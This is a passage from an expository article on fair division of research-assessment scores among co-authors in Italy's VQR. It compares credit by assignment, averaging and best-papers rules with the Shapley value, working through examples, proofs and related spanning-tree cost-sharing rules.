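X and Z have equally good records, and neither needs a weak paper to fill a place, but one of them loses a quarter of their score because Y had a place to fill. Credit by assignment avoids this loss, since Y is the formal submitter either way and X and Z keep 3 points each. The Shapley value also gives X and Z 3 points each, because a paper worth 0 never changes the score any coalition can reach.

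### Three researchers and eight papers

An example from Lupia and colleagues contains both kinds of arbitrariness. Researchers r1, r2 and r3 may submit two papers each, and they have written eight:

| Paper | Authors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | r1 | 7 |
| p2 | r1, r2 and r3 | 10 |
| p3 | r1 and r2 | 6 |
| p4 | r2 | 7 |
| p5 | r2 | 6 |
| p6 and p7 | r3 | 7 and 8, in some order |
| p8 | r3 | 7 |

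The best total is 45. Papers p1, p2, p4, p6 and p7 supply 39 of it, and the sixth place can go to either p3 or p5, each worth 6. (r3 could also replace the solo paper worth 7 with p8, but this would not change anyone's score under the rules compared here.) If p3 goes in, r1 and r2 must also settle which of them submits p3 and which submits p2, since they wrote both. That makes three ways to reach 45:

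| Rule | p3 goes in, r1 submits it | p3 goes in, r2 submits it | p5 goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned papers | 13, 17, 15 | 17, 13, 15 | 17, 13, 15 |
| Average of submitted papers | 7.67, 7.67, 8.33 | 7.67, 7.67, 8.33 | 8.5, 7.67, 8.33 |
| Shapley value | 14.5, 14.5, 16 | 14.5, 14.5, 16 | 14.5, 14.5, 16 |

Each cell lists the scores of r1, r2 and r3 in that order. With credit by assignment, 4 points move between r1 and r2 depending on who submits the 10-point paper. If they work in different departments, the departments' scores change by the same amount. r3 always gets 15 and nothing for p2, although r3 is one of its authors.

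Averaging ignores who submits which paper, so the first two columns agree, but the result still depends on which papers are selected. With p3 included, r1 has three submitted papers worth 7, 10 and 6, which average 23/3. If the university submits p5 instead of p3, r1 has only the papers worth 7 and 10, and r1's average rises to 17/2 simply because one of r1's papers was left out.

The Shapley value stays the same because each coalition's worth does. Whichever of the two selections we start from, r1 and r2 can each reach 17 alone, and r3 can reach 18. The pair r1 and r2 can reach 30, either of them with r3 can reach 32, and all three can reach 45. The sixth paper matters only when r1 and r2 are both present, and then p3 and p5 are equally good choices. If only one of r1 and r2 is present, that one has two better papers to submit. r1 adds 17 when joining first, 13 after r2 alone, 14 after r3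 alone and 13 when joining last. Its Shapley value is the weighted average of these, 14.5.

Lupia and colleagues add that r2's average is also higher with p3 than with p5, but the authorship they describe does not support this. r2 is an author of both papers, and each is worth 6, so r2's average is 23/3 either way. The remark would be correct if r1 had written p3 alone, because r2's average would then be 17/2 with p3 and 23/3 with p5. The Shapley values would still be 14.5, 14.5 and 16. The mistake does not affect their argument, since one researcher whose score changes is enough to show that averaging depends on the selection.

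The remark also becomes correct if the university scales the averages so that they add up to 45, as it would have to do to restore budget balance:

| Scaled averages | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3 goes in | 14.6 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| p5 goes in | 15.6 | 14.1 | 15.3 |

Before scaling, the choice between p3 and p5 affected only r1. After scaling, it affects everyone, because a higher average gives r1 a larger share of a fixed total. For example, r3 loses half a point because of a choice between two papers that r3 did not help write.

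### Bird's rule for sharing the cost of a network

The same problem arises when people share costs. Suppose several towns want power from one plant. A town can connect to the plant directly or through another town, and the cheapest network that reaches everyone is a tree, meaning it has no loops. In *On cost allocation for a spanning tree*, Bird (1976) proposed dividing the network's cost by having each town pay for the first link on its path to the plant.

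If connecting either of two users, A and B, to the supplier costs 2 and connecting them to each other costs 1, two networks tie for cheapest at a total of 3. One runs from the supplier to A and then to B, so Bird's rule charges A 2 and B 1. The other runs through B first and reverses the charges. The users are interchangeable, but one pays twice as much as the other because of a choice that doesn't affect the total. The Shapley value charges each of them 1.5, since each adds 2 when joining first and 1 when joining second.

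Dutta and Kar (2003) note in *Cost Monotonicity, Consistency and Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* that Bird's method does not define a rule when there are several cheapest trees, because it gives more than one answer. They extend it by breaking ties according to an ordering of the users and averaging the charges over all orderings. In the example, this also charges each user 1.5.

A university could likewise average each person's score over all the optimal selections. The choice of selection would then no longer matter, but scores could still jump when a small change breaks a tie. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga give an example in *A fair rule in minimum cost spanning tree problems*, where connecting user 1 to the supplier costs 10, connecting the two users costs 2, and connecting user 2 to the supplier costs $10 + x$. When $x = 0$, the averaged rule charges each user 6. When $x$ is even slightly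 above 0, the only cheapest tree connects user 2 through user 1, and the rule charges user 1 10 and user 2 2, so the user with the cheaper connection to the supplier pays five times as much as the other.

The jump can also raise a user's charge when their connection becomes cheaper. In an example from Dutta and Kar, user 1's connection to the supplier costs 4, user 2's costs 4.5, and the link between them costs 3. Under Bird's rule, user 1 pays 4 and user 2 pays 3. If the cost of user 2's connection falls to 3.5, the cheapest tree connects user 1 through user 2, who then pays 3.5. Under the Shapley value, the same change lowers user 2's charge from 3.75 to 3.

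The same thing can happen with research scores. Suppose two co-authors can each submit one paper. They have a joint paper worth 1, and each has a solo paper worth 0.1. Either can submit the joint paper, and averaging over the two optimal assignments gives each of them 0.55. If the second co-author's solo paper is worth 0.4 instead, the university gets the highest total by submitting it and assigning the joint paper to the first co-author. Credit by assignment then gives the first co-author 1 and the second 0.4, so the second loses 0.15 by having a better solo paper. The Shapley value rises from 0.55 to 0.7 for both.

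### Rules that do not depend on the tree

Dutta and Kar call a rule tree invariant if it depends only on the set of cheapest trees. Bird's averaged rule is tree invariant, but its charges can still jump because a tiny change in one cost can remove a tree from the set. The same is true of the rule Dutta and Kar propose, which charges 2 to user 1 and 10 to user 2 in the example when $x$ is above 0. They designed it so that no group pays more than its own separate network would cost, which the Shapley value does not guarantee in these problems.

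The Shapley value has no jumps, but it depends on the cost of links that nobody builds. In Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga's example, user 1 pays $6 - x/2$ and user 2 pays $6 + x/2$. With $x = 100$, user 2 pays 56 and user 1 receives 44. The users would pay 10 and 110 separately but 12 together, so splitting the savings equally gives each of them 54. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga consider it unfair for anyone to profit from being connected. They argue that the unbuilt link should be irrelevant and that both users should pay 6 whatever $x$ is.

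Their rule first lowers the cost of every unbuilt link as far as possible without making the cheapest tree any cheaper. The lowered cost equals the cost of the most expensive link on the path in the tree between the same two points. In the example, the path from the supplier to user 2 has links costing 10 and 2, so the cost of the direct link falls from $10 + x$ to 10. The rule then charges each user the Shapley value of the game with these lowered costs, which is 6 each. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2021), in *A review of cooperative rules and their associated algorithms*, call it the folk rule and note that the lowered costs are the same whichever cheapest tree we start from. Bergantiños, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The folk rule for minimum cost spanning tree problems with multiple sources*, extend it to users who need connections to several suppliers, and the charges still do not depend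 on the tree.

Whether unbuilt links should count is debatable. User 2 would pay 110 alone. Under the folk rule, user 2 saves 104 and user 1 saves only 4. Someone who thinks user 1 should be paid for providing such a valuable connection will prefer the Shapley value of the original costs.

Research assessment leaves less room for this dispute because the agency scores only the papers it receives. Unsubmitted papers have no official value, so the university must calculate the Shapley value from whichever optimal selection it submitted. For r1, r2 and r3, both selections give the same Shapley values, and a theorem by Greco and Scarcello extends this result beyond the example.

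## When does the Shapley value not depend on the selection?

Once the group has fixed its goods, moving one of them from one contributor to another changes nobody's Shapley value. The Shapley value depends only on the worths of coalitions, and a coalition's worth is a total that stays the same whichever member holds which good. The two agents who can hold goods worth 25 and 26 either way round therefore each receive 25.5.

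The choice of goods is harder, because the university must calculate every coalition's worth from the submitted papers alone. Let $v_H(S)$ be the best total that coalition $S$ can reach using only goods in the set $H$, and let $v(S)$ be the best total using all the goods. If $H$ leaves out a paper that some coalition $S$ needs to reach $v(S)$, then $v_H(S)$ is too low. Two optimal selections could leave out different papers and so produce different Shapley values.

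The university could fill the gap with the authors' own estimates. In an earlier version of their paper, Greco and Scarcello consider dividing the official total in proportion to the estimated value of everything each person has written. These shares do not depend on which papers the university submits. But authors would gain by overrating papers that nobody will check, and Greco and Scarcello doubt that colleagues would agree to a division based on unverified scores. They therefore require that estimates for unsubmitted papers not affect anyone's share.

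### The selected goods are enough

Their main theorem shows that the submitted papers contain all the necessary information. Suppose $H$ is an optimal selection for the whole group. Then

$$v_H(S) = v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

Any coalition can reach its best total without using a good that the full group left unused. When people leave, those who remain can use the goods the leavers held, and each person's limit on goods stays the same, so nobody has to look further down their list than before.

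Greco and Scarcello prove the theorem by contradiction. They suppose that a coalition could do better with an unselected good and show that the whole group could then have done better too. Removing one person at a time gives a shorter proof.

1. Replace each contributor who may take several goods by copies who may take one each. This changes no worth, and removing the contributor now means removing the copies in turn. It is therefore enough to show that when one copy leaves, the rest can reach their best total with goods that the group was already using.
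2. Let $M$ be a best assignment for the group, and let $i$ be the copy who leaves. If $i$ holds nothing in $M$, the others already hold all the goods in it, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $L$ be a best assignment for those who remain, chosen freely from all the goods, including unselected ones.
3. Start from the good that $i$ holds in $M$ and find the person who holds it in $L$. Then take the good which that person holds in $M$, find who holds it in $L$, and so on. Nobody holds more than one good in either assignment, so the chain never loops. It stops at a good that nobody holds in $L$ or at a person who holds nothing in $M$. Every good on the chain is one that somebody holds in $M$.
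4. Change $M$ by giving each person on the chain the good they hold in $L$, which leaves $i$ with nothing. Call the result $M'$. It is a valid assignment for those who remain, and it uses only goods from $M$. Change $L$ in the opposite way, giving each person on the chain, including $i$, the good they hold in $M$. Call this $L'$. It is a valid assignment for the group with $i$.
5. The two changes only swap goods between the assignments, so $M'$ and $L'$ together are worth as much as $M$ and $L$ together. $L'$ cannot be worth more than $M$, which is a best assignment for the same people. $M'$ is therefore worth at least as much as $L$, so it is a best assignment for those who remain.

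We can get from the whole group to any coalition $S$ by repeating the argument for each copy that leaves, and no step requires a new good.

The example with three researchers and eight papers shows how the chains work. Suppose the university submits p5 and leaves out p3. Researcher r1 holds p1 and p2, r2 holds p4 and p5, and r3 holds p6 and p7. If r1 leaves, nobody else can claim p1, so that chain ends at once. The other chain starts at p2, the joint paper worth 10. r2 takes p2 and gives up p5, which is worth 6 and which nobody needs any more. The total falls from 45 to 32, the best that r2 and r3 can reach with all eight papers. If r2 leaves as well, r3 takes p2, drops a paper worth 7 and reaches 18, which is again the best possible.

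Each contributor may have a different cap, and Greco and Scarcello say their results also hold when everyone must take a minimum number of goods. A good's value may also depend on who receives it. The earlier version mentions interdisciplinary papers, which a different panel could score for each author. The agency would then have to report every panel's score for each submitted paper. If it scored a paper only for the author who formally submitted it, the university could not calculate the worths of coalitions without that author.

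### Selections that tie only on estimates

Selection independence follows because all optimal selections give the same worths, and therefore the same Shapley values. Any other rule that uses only the worths, including the Banzhaf value and equal surplus division, is also selection independent, so the property is not unique to the Shapley value. It excludes rules that use information about the selection itself, such as credit by assignment and averages of submitted papers.

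The theorem applies only to selections that are optimal under the official scores, but a university has to choose before it knows those scores. Lupia and colleagues assume that the university's estimates match the final scores, and they call this assumption immaterial because they are concerned with dividing the final total. But the assumption does matter for whether the Shapley value depends on the selection, as the case of researchers A and B shows.

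Suppose their university wrongly expects A's solo paper P3 to score 0, when the agency would give it 0.8. Two submissions then appear to tie at 4.6. In one, A submits P1, P2 and P4, and B submits P5, P6 and the worthless P7. In the other, A submits P1, P2 and P3, and B submits P4, P5 and P6.

| Paper left out | Official total | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
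| P7 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The university had no reason to prefer either submission, but each researcher's score depends on the choice. No division rule could prevent this, because leaving out P3 means there is 0.8 less to divide. No one would find out either, because P3 would never receive an official score.

### What every group is sure to receive

Selection independence is a weak requirement, since equal division also meets it. Greco and Scarcello show why it is not enough by changing the example in which two agents share 51. If one good that only the second agent can use is worth 110 instead of 10, the total rises to 151. The group would lose 25 without the first agent and 125 without the second, but equal division would give each of them 75.5. The Shapley value gives the first agent 25.5 and the second 125.5.

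They therefore add marginality, the requirement that every group receive at least what the total would lose if that group were absent. The Shapley value meets it in every allocation game, and it also respects an upper limit. For every coalition $S$,

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus S) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \;\le\; v(S).$$

Both limits depend on the game being submodular, which means that a contributor never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Greco and Scarcello credit this property to Moulin's *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money* (1992). For people who take one good each, it goes back at least to Shapley's *Complements and Substitutes in the Optimal Assignment Problem* (1958), a RAND memorandum about assigning workers to machines. Shapley showed that two workers are always substitutes, meaning that having one never makes the other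 more useful. Two machines are also substitutes, while a worker and a machine are complements.

The chains from the theorem also prove submodularity. Take a coalition $S$ and two more people, $i$ and $j$. Let $M$ be a best assignment for all of them and $L$ a best assignment for $S$ alone, and follow the chain that starts from $i$. It never reaches $j$, because everyone after $i$ on the chain holds a good in $L$. Swapping along the chain turns $M$ into an assignment for $S$ and $j$, and $L$ into an assignment for $S$ and $i$. The combined value does not change, so

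$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) + v(S) \;\le\; v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S \cup \{i\}).$$

After rearranging, this means that $i$ adds no more when $j$ is present than when $j$ is absent. We can apply this inequality one copy at a time to cover contributors with larger caps.

The upper limit on a group $S$'s share comes from comparing any order of joining with one in which only the members of $S$ join, in the same sequence. Each member adds at least as much in the shorter order, because fewer people are already there. Their contributions in the shorter order add up to $v(S)$, so in the full order they add up to at most $v(S)$. This is true of every order and therefore of the average. By the same argument, everyone outside $S$ together receives at most $v(N \setminus S)$. By budget balance, $S$ receives the rest, so its lower limit is $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$.

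For the three researchers, the limits are as follows:

| Group | Loss to the total without the group | Sum of Shapley values | Worth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 13 | 14.5 | 17 |
| r2 | 13 | 14.5 | 17 |
| r3 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| r1 and r2 | 27 | 29 | 30 |
| r1 and r3 | 28 | 30.5 | 32 |
| r2 and r3 | 28 | 30.5 | 32 |

Credit by assignment also stays within these limits, because the goods assigned to a group cannot be worth more than the group could reach alone, and the same is true of everyone else's goods. Marginality therefore gives no reason to prefer the Shapley value to credit by assignment. The case for the Shapley value over that rule has to come from selection independence. Credit by assignment gives r1 13 under one optimal assignment and 17 under another, which are the two ends of r1's range.

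Moulin studied the more general problem of dividing goods among people who can compensate one another with money. The upper limit is one of Moulin's four axioms, the stand-alone test, which requires that no coalition end up better off than if it consumed all the goods itself. The other three are individual rationality, resource monotonicity (extra goods never make anyone worse off) and population solidarity (extra claimants never make anyone already there better off). Moulin found that efficient divisions can seldom satisfy all four, but that the Shapley value does when the goods are close enough substitutes for everyone, as when each person is assigned one good.

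Submodularity also explains why population solidarity holds. If we insert a newcomer into an order of joining, people ahead of the newcomer add as much as they did without the newcomer, and people behind add the same or less. Without r3, researchers r1 and r2 would get 15 each. With r3, who can also claim the paper worth 10, they get 14.5 each. A real colleague may help to write new papers, but in this model those would be extra goods, which never lower anyone's share.

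### The stricter measure of worth

Game theorists call the game based on Greco and Scarcello's stricter measure the dual:

$$d(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

Its Shapley values match those of the original game because reversing an order of joining turns one game's contributions into the other's. If the coalition $S$ has joined before $i$, then $i$ adds to the dual

$$d(S \cup \{i\}) - d(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v\bigl(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})\bigr).$$

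The right-hand side is what $i$ adds in the original game when joining after everyone who is neither $i$ nor in $S$. These people come before $i$ when the order is reversed, so each order in the dual gives $i$ the same contribution as the reversed order in the original game. Reversing all the orders gives the same set of orders, so $i$'s average contribution is the same in both games.

This equality holds in every game, not only in allocation games. By the theorem about selected goods, the university can also calculate either measure in an allocation game from the submitted papers alone. In the dual, marginality means that every group receives at least its worth, which is what it is entitled to under the stricter measure. Game theorists call the set of divisions with this property the core.

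### Could someone do better under another selection?

Greco and Scarcello also claim a stronger property, individual optimality, which means that an optimal selection gives each person at least as high a share as any other selection the group could have made, including selections with a lower total. For example, A and B each score 0.4 less when their university leaves out P3. Greco and Scarcello derive two fairness conditions from this property, envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency. Envy-freeness means that nobody would gain from an allocation that gave them some of another person's goods. Pareto efficiency means that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

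The property holds, but their proof contains an error. They correctly show that an optimal selection gives every coalition at least as high a worth as any other selection does. They then cite as well known that raising the worths of coalitions never lowers anyone's Shapley value, which is false. Suppose two people achieve nothing alone and 1 together, so that each gets 1/2. If the first person becomes able to achieve 1 alone, no coalition's worth falls, but the second person now adds nothing in either order of joining, so the second person's share drops from 1/2 to 0.

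The claim fails even when restricted to allocation games. Suppose two researchers have two places each and one solo paper each, and both papers are worth 1, so each researcher gets 1. Adding the first researcher's name to the second's paper raises the first researcher's worth alone from 1 to 2 and lowers no coalition's worth, but the second researcher's share falls to 1/2. The same thing happens in networks where a coalition's worth is the largest flow it can carry. According to *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025), when the maximum flow increases, another player's Shapley value may rise or fall, depending on whether the players are complements or substitutes.

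Greco and Scarcello cite Young for the claim, among others, but Young's monotonicity condition concerns marginal contributions, not worths. The proof can be repaired by showing that an extra good never lowers anyone's marginal contributions, which is the other half of Shapley's 1958 result. Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, write it out as an inequality between buyers and sellers. For a contributor $i$ outside $S$ and a good $g$ outside $H$, it becomes

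$$v_{H \cup \{g\}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{H \cup \{g\}}(S) \;\ge\; v_H(S \cup \{i\}) - v_H(S).$$

The proof again uses chains. Let $M$ be a best assignment for $S$ and $i$ from the goods in $H$, and let $L$ be a best assignment for $S$ when $g$ is also available. If $L$ does not use $g$, the extra good adds no value for $S$ and cannot lower the value of the coalition with $i$, so the inequality holds. Otherwise, consider the chain that starts from $g$ and the person who holds it in $L$. Since $i$ holds nothing in $L$, the chain never reaches $i$. Swapping the two assignments along the chain gives $g$ to the coalition with $i$ instead of to $S$ and leaves the combined value unchanged. The rearranged inequality follows.

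If we start from any selection and add the remaining goods one at a time, each person's marginal contributions rise or stay the same at every step, and so does their Shapley value. By the theorem, the worths when all the goods are available are the same as those from an optimal selection, so an optimal selection gives everyone at least as much as the original one. If the original selection was not optimal, someone gains strictly, because the total is higher and budget balance distributes all of it.

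Moulin had in effect already proved the missing step, since it amounts to resource monotonicity.

### Goods that are worth more together

All of these proofs split a contributor into copies who take one good each. That is possible only if a good's value to a contributor does not depend on which other goods they hold. Suppose agent 1 may take two goods and values a and b together at 4, but either of them alone at 0. Agent 1 also values c at 2, with or without a or b. Agent 2 may take one good and values only a, at 2.

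The highest total is 4, and the group can reach it in two ways. It can select a and b and give both to agent 1, or select a and c and give c to agent 1 and a to agent 2.

| Selection | Worth of agent 1 alone | Worth of agent 2 alone | Worth of both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |

The theorem fails when agent 1 is alone. When agent 2 leaves the group that selected a and c, good a becomes free, but agent 1 can use it only with b, which the group did not select. Agent 1 therefore needs a new good to reach its best total. Individual optimality also fails, because each agent does better under a different selection. Resource monotonicity fails because adding b to the selection of a and c lowers agent 2's share from 2 to 1.

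An assessment could create this problem if it gave credit for a dataset only when the university also submitted the article describing it. Caps do not cause it. Goods are gross substitutes if raising the price of some never reduces anyone's demand for the others. Goods whose values simply add up have this property, and *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (2024) includes a lemma showing that they still have it when a person may take only a limited number of goods.

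Complementary goods can also break marginality, even when there is only one possible selection. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, gives an example with two goods and three buyers. Buyer 1 wants only the pair and values it at 2. Buyer 2 values the first good at 2, and buyer 3 values the second at 2. The best total is 4, when buyers 2 and 3 each get the good they value. If either of them leaves, the best total falls by 2. If both leave, it still falls by only 2, because buyer 1 can then take the pair.

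When the buyers are the contributors, buyer 3 adds 2 in every order except the one where buyer 1 joins first and buyer 3 second. In that order buyer 3 adds nothing, because buyer 1 alone already reaches 2 and buyers 1 and 3 together also reach only 2. The game is not submodular, because buyer 3 adds 2 after buyers 1 and 2 have joined but nothing after buyer 1 alone.

| Buyer | Loss to the total without the buyer | Shapley value |
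|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 |

The Shapley value gives buyers 2 and 3 less than the total would lose without them, and gives buyer 1 a share even though the total would lose nothing without that buyer. Credit by assignment does satisfy marginality here. It gives the buyers 0, 2 and 2, and every group receives at least what the total would lose without it.

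## Which rules did Italy's research assessment use, and what did they violate?

The theorem about selected goods means a university can calculate everyone's Shapley value from the papers it submitted. In *Fair division rules for funds distribution*, Greco and Scarcello (2013) proposed dividing the results of the first VQR this way while that round was still in progress. The official rules were different, and each broke at least one requirement.

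### How the assessment works

ANVUR, Italy's national agency for evaluating universities and research, runs the VQR. It grades the output of universities and public research institutes, and the ministry uses the grades to allocate part of their state funding. Celletti (2026), in *The Italian research evaluation and the international context*, who coordinated the latest round, lists four rounds so far. The number of papers required has changed each time:

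| Years assessed | When ANVUR assessed them | Papers per university researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 2011–2013 | up to 3 |
| 2011–2014 | 2015–2017 | up to 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | 3 on average |
| 2020–2024 | 2023–2026 | 2.5 on average |

*When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018) notes that Italy has no teaching-only universities. Every professor is therefore expected to do research and submit papers for assessment, so a university may want a strong researcher to let a co-author who has published less submit their joint paper.

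Lupia and colleagues describe the 2011–2014 round, which had four steps:

1. Researchers estimated the value of their own publications. In some fields they could use reference tables that ANVUR had published.
2. The university chose up to two publications per person, aiming for the highest total, and assigned each one to a single author.
3. ANVUR scored every submitted publication 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. Expert reviewers judged some of them, so a score could differ from the university's estimate.
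4. The university's score was the sum of these scores, and its research funding from the ministry in the following years was proportional to that sum.

Choosing the papers means solving the allocation game's maximisation problem with a cap of two papers per author. Assigning the papers to authors only shows that the university has respected the cap.

The VQR determines a performance-related part of the state's core grant to universities. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* reports that this grant made up 56 per cent of university income around the time of the first round.

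### Further uses of the scores

ANVUR and the ministry then used the scores of individual papers to judge smaller units. According to Lupia and colleagues, there were three such uses in the 2011–2014 round:

- A department's score was the sum of the scores of the papers assigned to its members.
- Recently hired researchers were scored in the same way, on the papers assigned to them. These scores greatly influenced the university's later funding.
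- Members of PhD committees were scored on the best papers they had co-authored, out of all the papers submitted to the VQR. It did not matter who had formally submitted them.

The first two uses give credit by assignment. The rule for PhD committees ignores the assignment, so a joint paper can count for each of its authors. Greco and Scarcello describe this rule for the first round, when it counted each person's best three papers.

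The scores also came to count in evaluations of degree courses, and Greco and Scarcello report that universities wanted to use them to distribute bonuses among their staff. ANVUR ranks departments on a standardised index built from the scores, and the top 350 can compete for extra money as "Departments of Excellence".

### Four rules for the same two researchers

Greco and Scarcello give an example with two researchers, A and B, who work in different departments and may each submit three papers. Their combined score is highest, at 5.4, when A leaves their joint paper P4 to B. The example compares the official rules with the Shapley value and with a proposal, much discussed at the time, to score researchers on the average of all their evaluated papers. Multiplying that average by three makes it comparable with the other scores.

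| Rule | Use | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned papers | departments and recent hires | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Three times the average | proposal | 2.85 | 2.60 | 5.45 |
| Best three papers | PhD committees | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Shapley value | proposal | 2.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

Scores based on assigned papers add up to the university's total, but they depend on which papers it selects. Suppose B's weakest paper, P7, is worth 0.8 instead of 0. The university can now reach the best total, still 5.4, in two ways. If A gives P4 to B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 2.6, as before. If A keeps P4 and B submits P7, A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.4. The Shapley values are 2.9 for A and 2.5 for B in either case.

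The university has no reason to prefer either of the two submissions until recent hires are scored. If only A is a recent hire, assigning P4 to A raises the university's recruitment score by 0.2, and the university loses nothing. If only B is a recent hire, assigning P4 to B has the same effect. The recruitment score therefore depends on which submission the university chose as well as on whom it hired.

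One rule gives each author three times the average score of their evaluated papers. A's four papers, P1 to P4, add up to 3.8, so their average is 0.95 and A gets 2.85. B's three papers add up to 2.6, so B gets 2.6. Together they get 5.45, which exceeds the total of 5.4 because P4 counts in both averages. Greco and Scarcello point out that P3, which is good but not excellent, lowers the average of all A's papers, including the two A wrote alone, while B gets the full benefit of P4. Scaling the scores down to add up to 5.4 leaves A with 2.82 and B with 2.58, which moves A even further from its Shapley value of 2.9.

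The scores under this rule can also add up to less than the university's total. In the earlier case of X, Y and Z, where X's average fell because Y submitted their weak joint paper, the three scores are 2.25, 0 and 3, which add up to 5.25 instead of 6. Scaling them up gives X 2.57 and Z 3.43. X and Z each add exactly 3 to every coalition, but the scaled rule shifts credit from X to Z. It violates equal treatment and marginality as well as selection independence.

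The **best three papers** rule gives A a score of 3, from P1, P2 and P4, and B a score of 2.6. A and B could reach these scores if each worked alone, so the rule is the same as full credit. By the theorem about selected goods, an optimal submission always contains enough papers for each person to reach that score, so the rule is selection independent. It also treats equal contributors equally and fails only budget balance.

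That failure can be large. Suppose the three members of a PhD committee have written three excellent papers together and nothing else of value. Each member scores 3, so the committee scores 9. A committee whose members have each written three excellent papers alone also scores 9, although its university can submit nine excellent papers and the first committee's university can submit only three. Greco and Scarcello say the first kind of group is plainly overvalued.

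### Why scaling does not rescue the best-papers rule

Scaling gives A and B 2.89 and 2.51, which are very close to their Shapley values. But Greco and Scarcello say that scaling still favours groups who share a few good papers, at the expense of everyone outside those groups.

Suppose, for example, that each person may submit one paper. Three people wrote one paper together, worth 1, and a fourth wrote another alone, also worth 1. The university submits both and scores 2.

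| | Each of the three co-authors | Fourth researcher | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best paper | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Best paper, scaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The fourth researcher adds 1 to every coalition but gets only 0.5 after scaling, while the three co-authors get 1.5 between them for a paper worth 1. If the co-authors belong to one department and the fourth researcher to another, the first department scores three times as much as the second, although each supplied one equally good paper.

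The loss grows with the number of co-authors. With $m$ authors on the joint paper, the best-paper scores add up to $m + 1$ and the total is still 2, so everyone gets

$$\frac{2}{m+1}.$$

With nine co-authors, the solo researcher gets 0.2. Adding a name to someone else's paper lowers the solo researcher's score. The additive repair gives the same result here, because everyone starts with the same score and loses the same amount.

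The excess comes entirely from counting the joint paper several times, but scaling makes everyone pay for it.

With optimal submissions, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Budget balance | Equal treatment | Selection independence | Marginality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned papers | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Three times the average | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Best papers | fails | holds | holds | holds |
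| Best papers, scaled | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Shapley value | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Like equal division, the scaled rule fails only marginality.

### The comparison at Sapienza

In *On the Shapley value and its application to the Italian VQR*, Demetrescu, Lupia and colleagues (2019) used data from the 2011–2014 round for Sapienza University of Rome, the largest university in Italy. They compared the scores of its departments and individual researchers under the official rules with their Shapley values. They report significant differences and conclude that the official allocation rules could be improved.

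By Lupia and colleagues' figures for the same round, the choice of rule could affect the scores of 1,135 of Sapienza's 3,562 researchers, or 32 per cent. For each of the other 2,427, the university would lose exactly as much without that researcher as the researcher could score alone. The lower and upper limits on the researcher's share are then equal, so the Shapley value, the best-papers rule and any optimal assignment all give the same score.

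This count depends on how Lupia and colleagues valued the papers. They used ANVUR's bibliometric tables where these existed, and they dropped 2,323 of the 5,909 publications because they were valued at 0. Better information about fields without tables could reveal more overlap between colleagues.

The effect on departments should be smaller than the effect on individuals, because shifts between two members of the same department cancel out. A department's score depends on the assignment only when its members share papers with other departments. Such papers are common in some places, and Greco and Scarcello mention some at Sapienza whose authors belonged to five different departments.

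### Shared papers in the 2020–2024 round

ANVUR finished the 2015–2019 round in July 2022 (Celletti, 2023, *VQR*) and issued the rules for the next one in October 2023. The *Bando Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2023), the official call for submissions, lets a university submit the same paper more than once, through different departments. Up to two departments can each submit a paper with five or fewer authors once. For papers with six or more authors, the limit is three departments in most of the natural sciences, medicine, agriculture and industrial engineering, and two in other fields.

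This removes the conflict between A and B, who work in different departments. With the cap still at three papers each, A can submit P1, P2 and P4, and B can submit P4, P5 and P6. The university's total rises from 5.4 to 5.6 because P4 now counts twice. All four rules give A 3.0 and B 2.6, since neither researcher has to give anything up for the other.

The conflict returns when a paper's authors belong to more departments than the limit allows. Suppose three people from three departments have written one paper worth 1 and have nothing else of value. Only two departments can submit it, so credit by assignment gives two of them 1 and the third 0, and the university must choose which gets 0. The Shapley value divides the total of 2 equally, giving each department 2/3.

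Shared papers also create a problem between universities, because each university gets full credit for a joint paper and the universities then compete for a limited amount of money. If the money is proportional to the scores, full credit is scaled, as in the case of the four researchers. Three universities that submit one joint paper would each receive as much as a fourth that submits an equally good paper of its own.

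The call limits this effect for papers with six or more authors. At most 35 institutions may submit such a paper in fields like physics and medicine, 10 in fields like mathematics and economics, and 5 in fields like law and history. If more submit it, each must add another paper and receives the average of the two scores. A university's score for a paper can therefore fall because other universities submitted it too.

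### Pooled places and individual scores

The first two rounds set a fixed cap on papers per person, but the last two have instead set a total for each department. In 2020–2024, that total is 2.5 times the number of researchers in the department, rounded down, and each researcher must supply between one and four papers. This gives departments more freedom to submit their best work, but it undermines the guarantees that the Shapley value provided for individuals.

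Suppose a department has two researchers, K and L. K has written three papers worth 1 and one worth 0.8, and L has written three papers worth 0.8. The department has five places, and its best total is 4.6. It can reach this total with K's four papers and one of L's, or with K's three best papers and two of L's. A researcher who worked alone would have two places, because 2.5 rounds down to 2. If we calculate the worths from the submitted papers, the two selections give different results:

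| Papers submitted | Worth of K alone | Worth of L alone | Worth of both | Shapley values of K and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K's four and one of L's | 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 2.9 and 1.7 |
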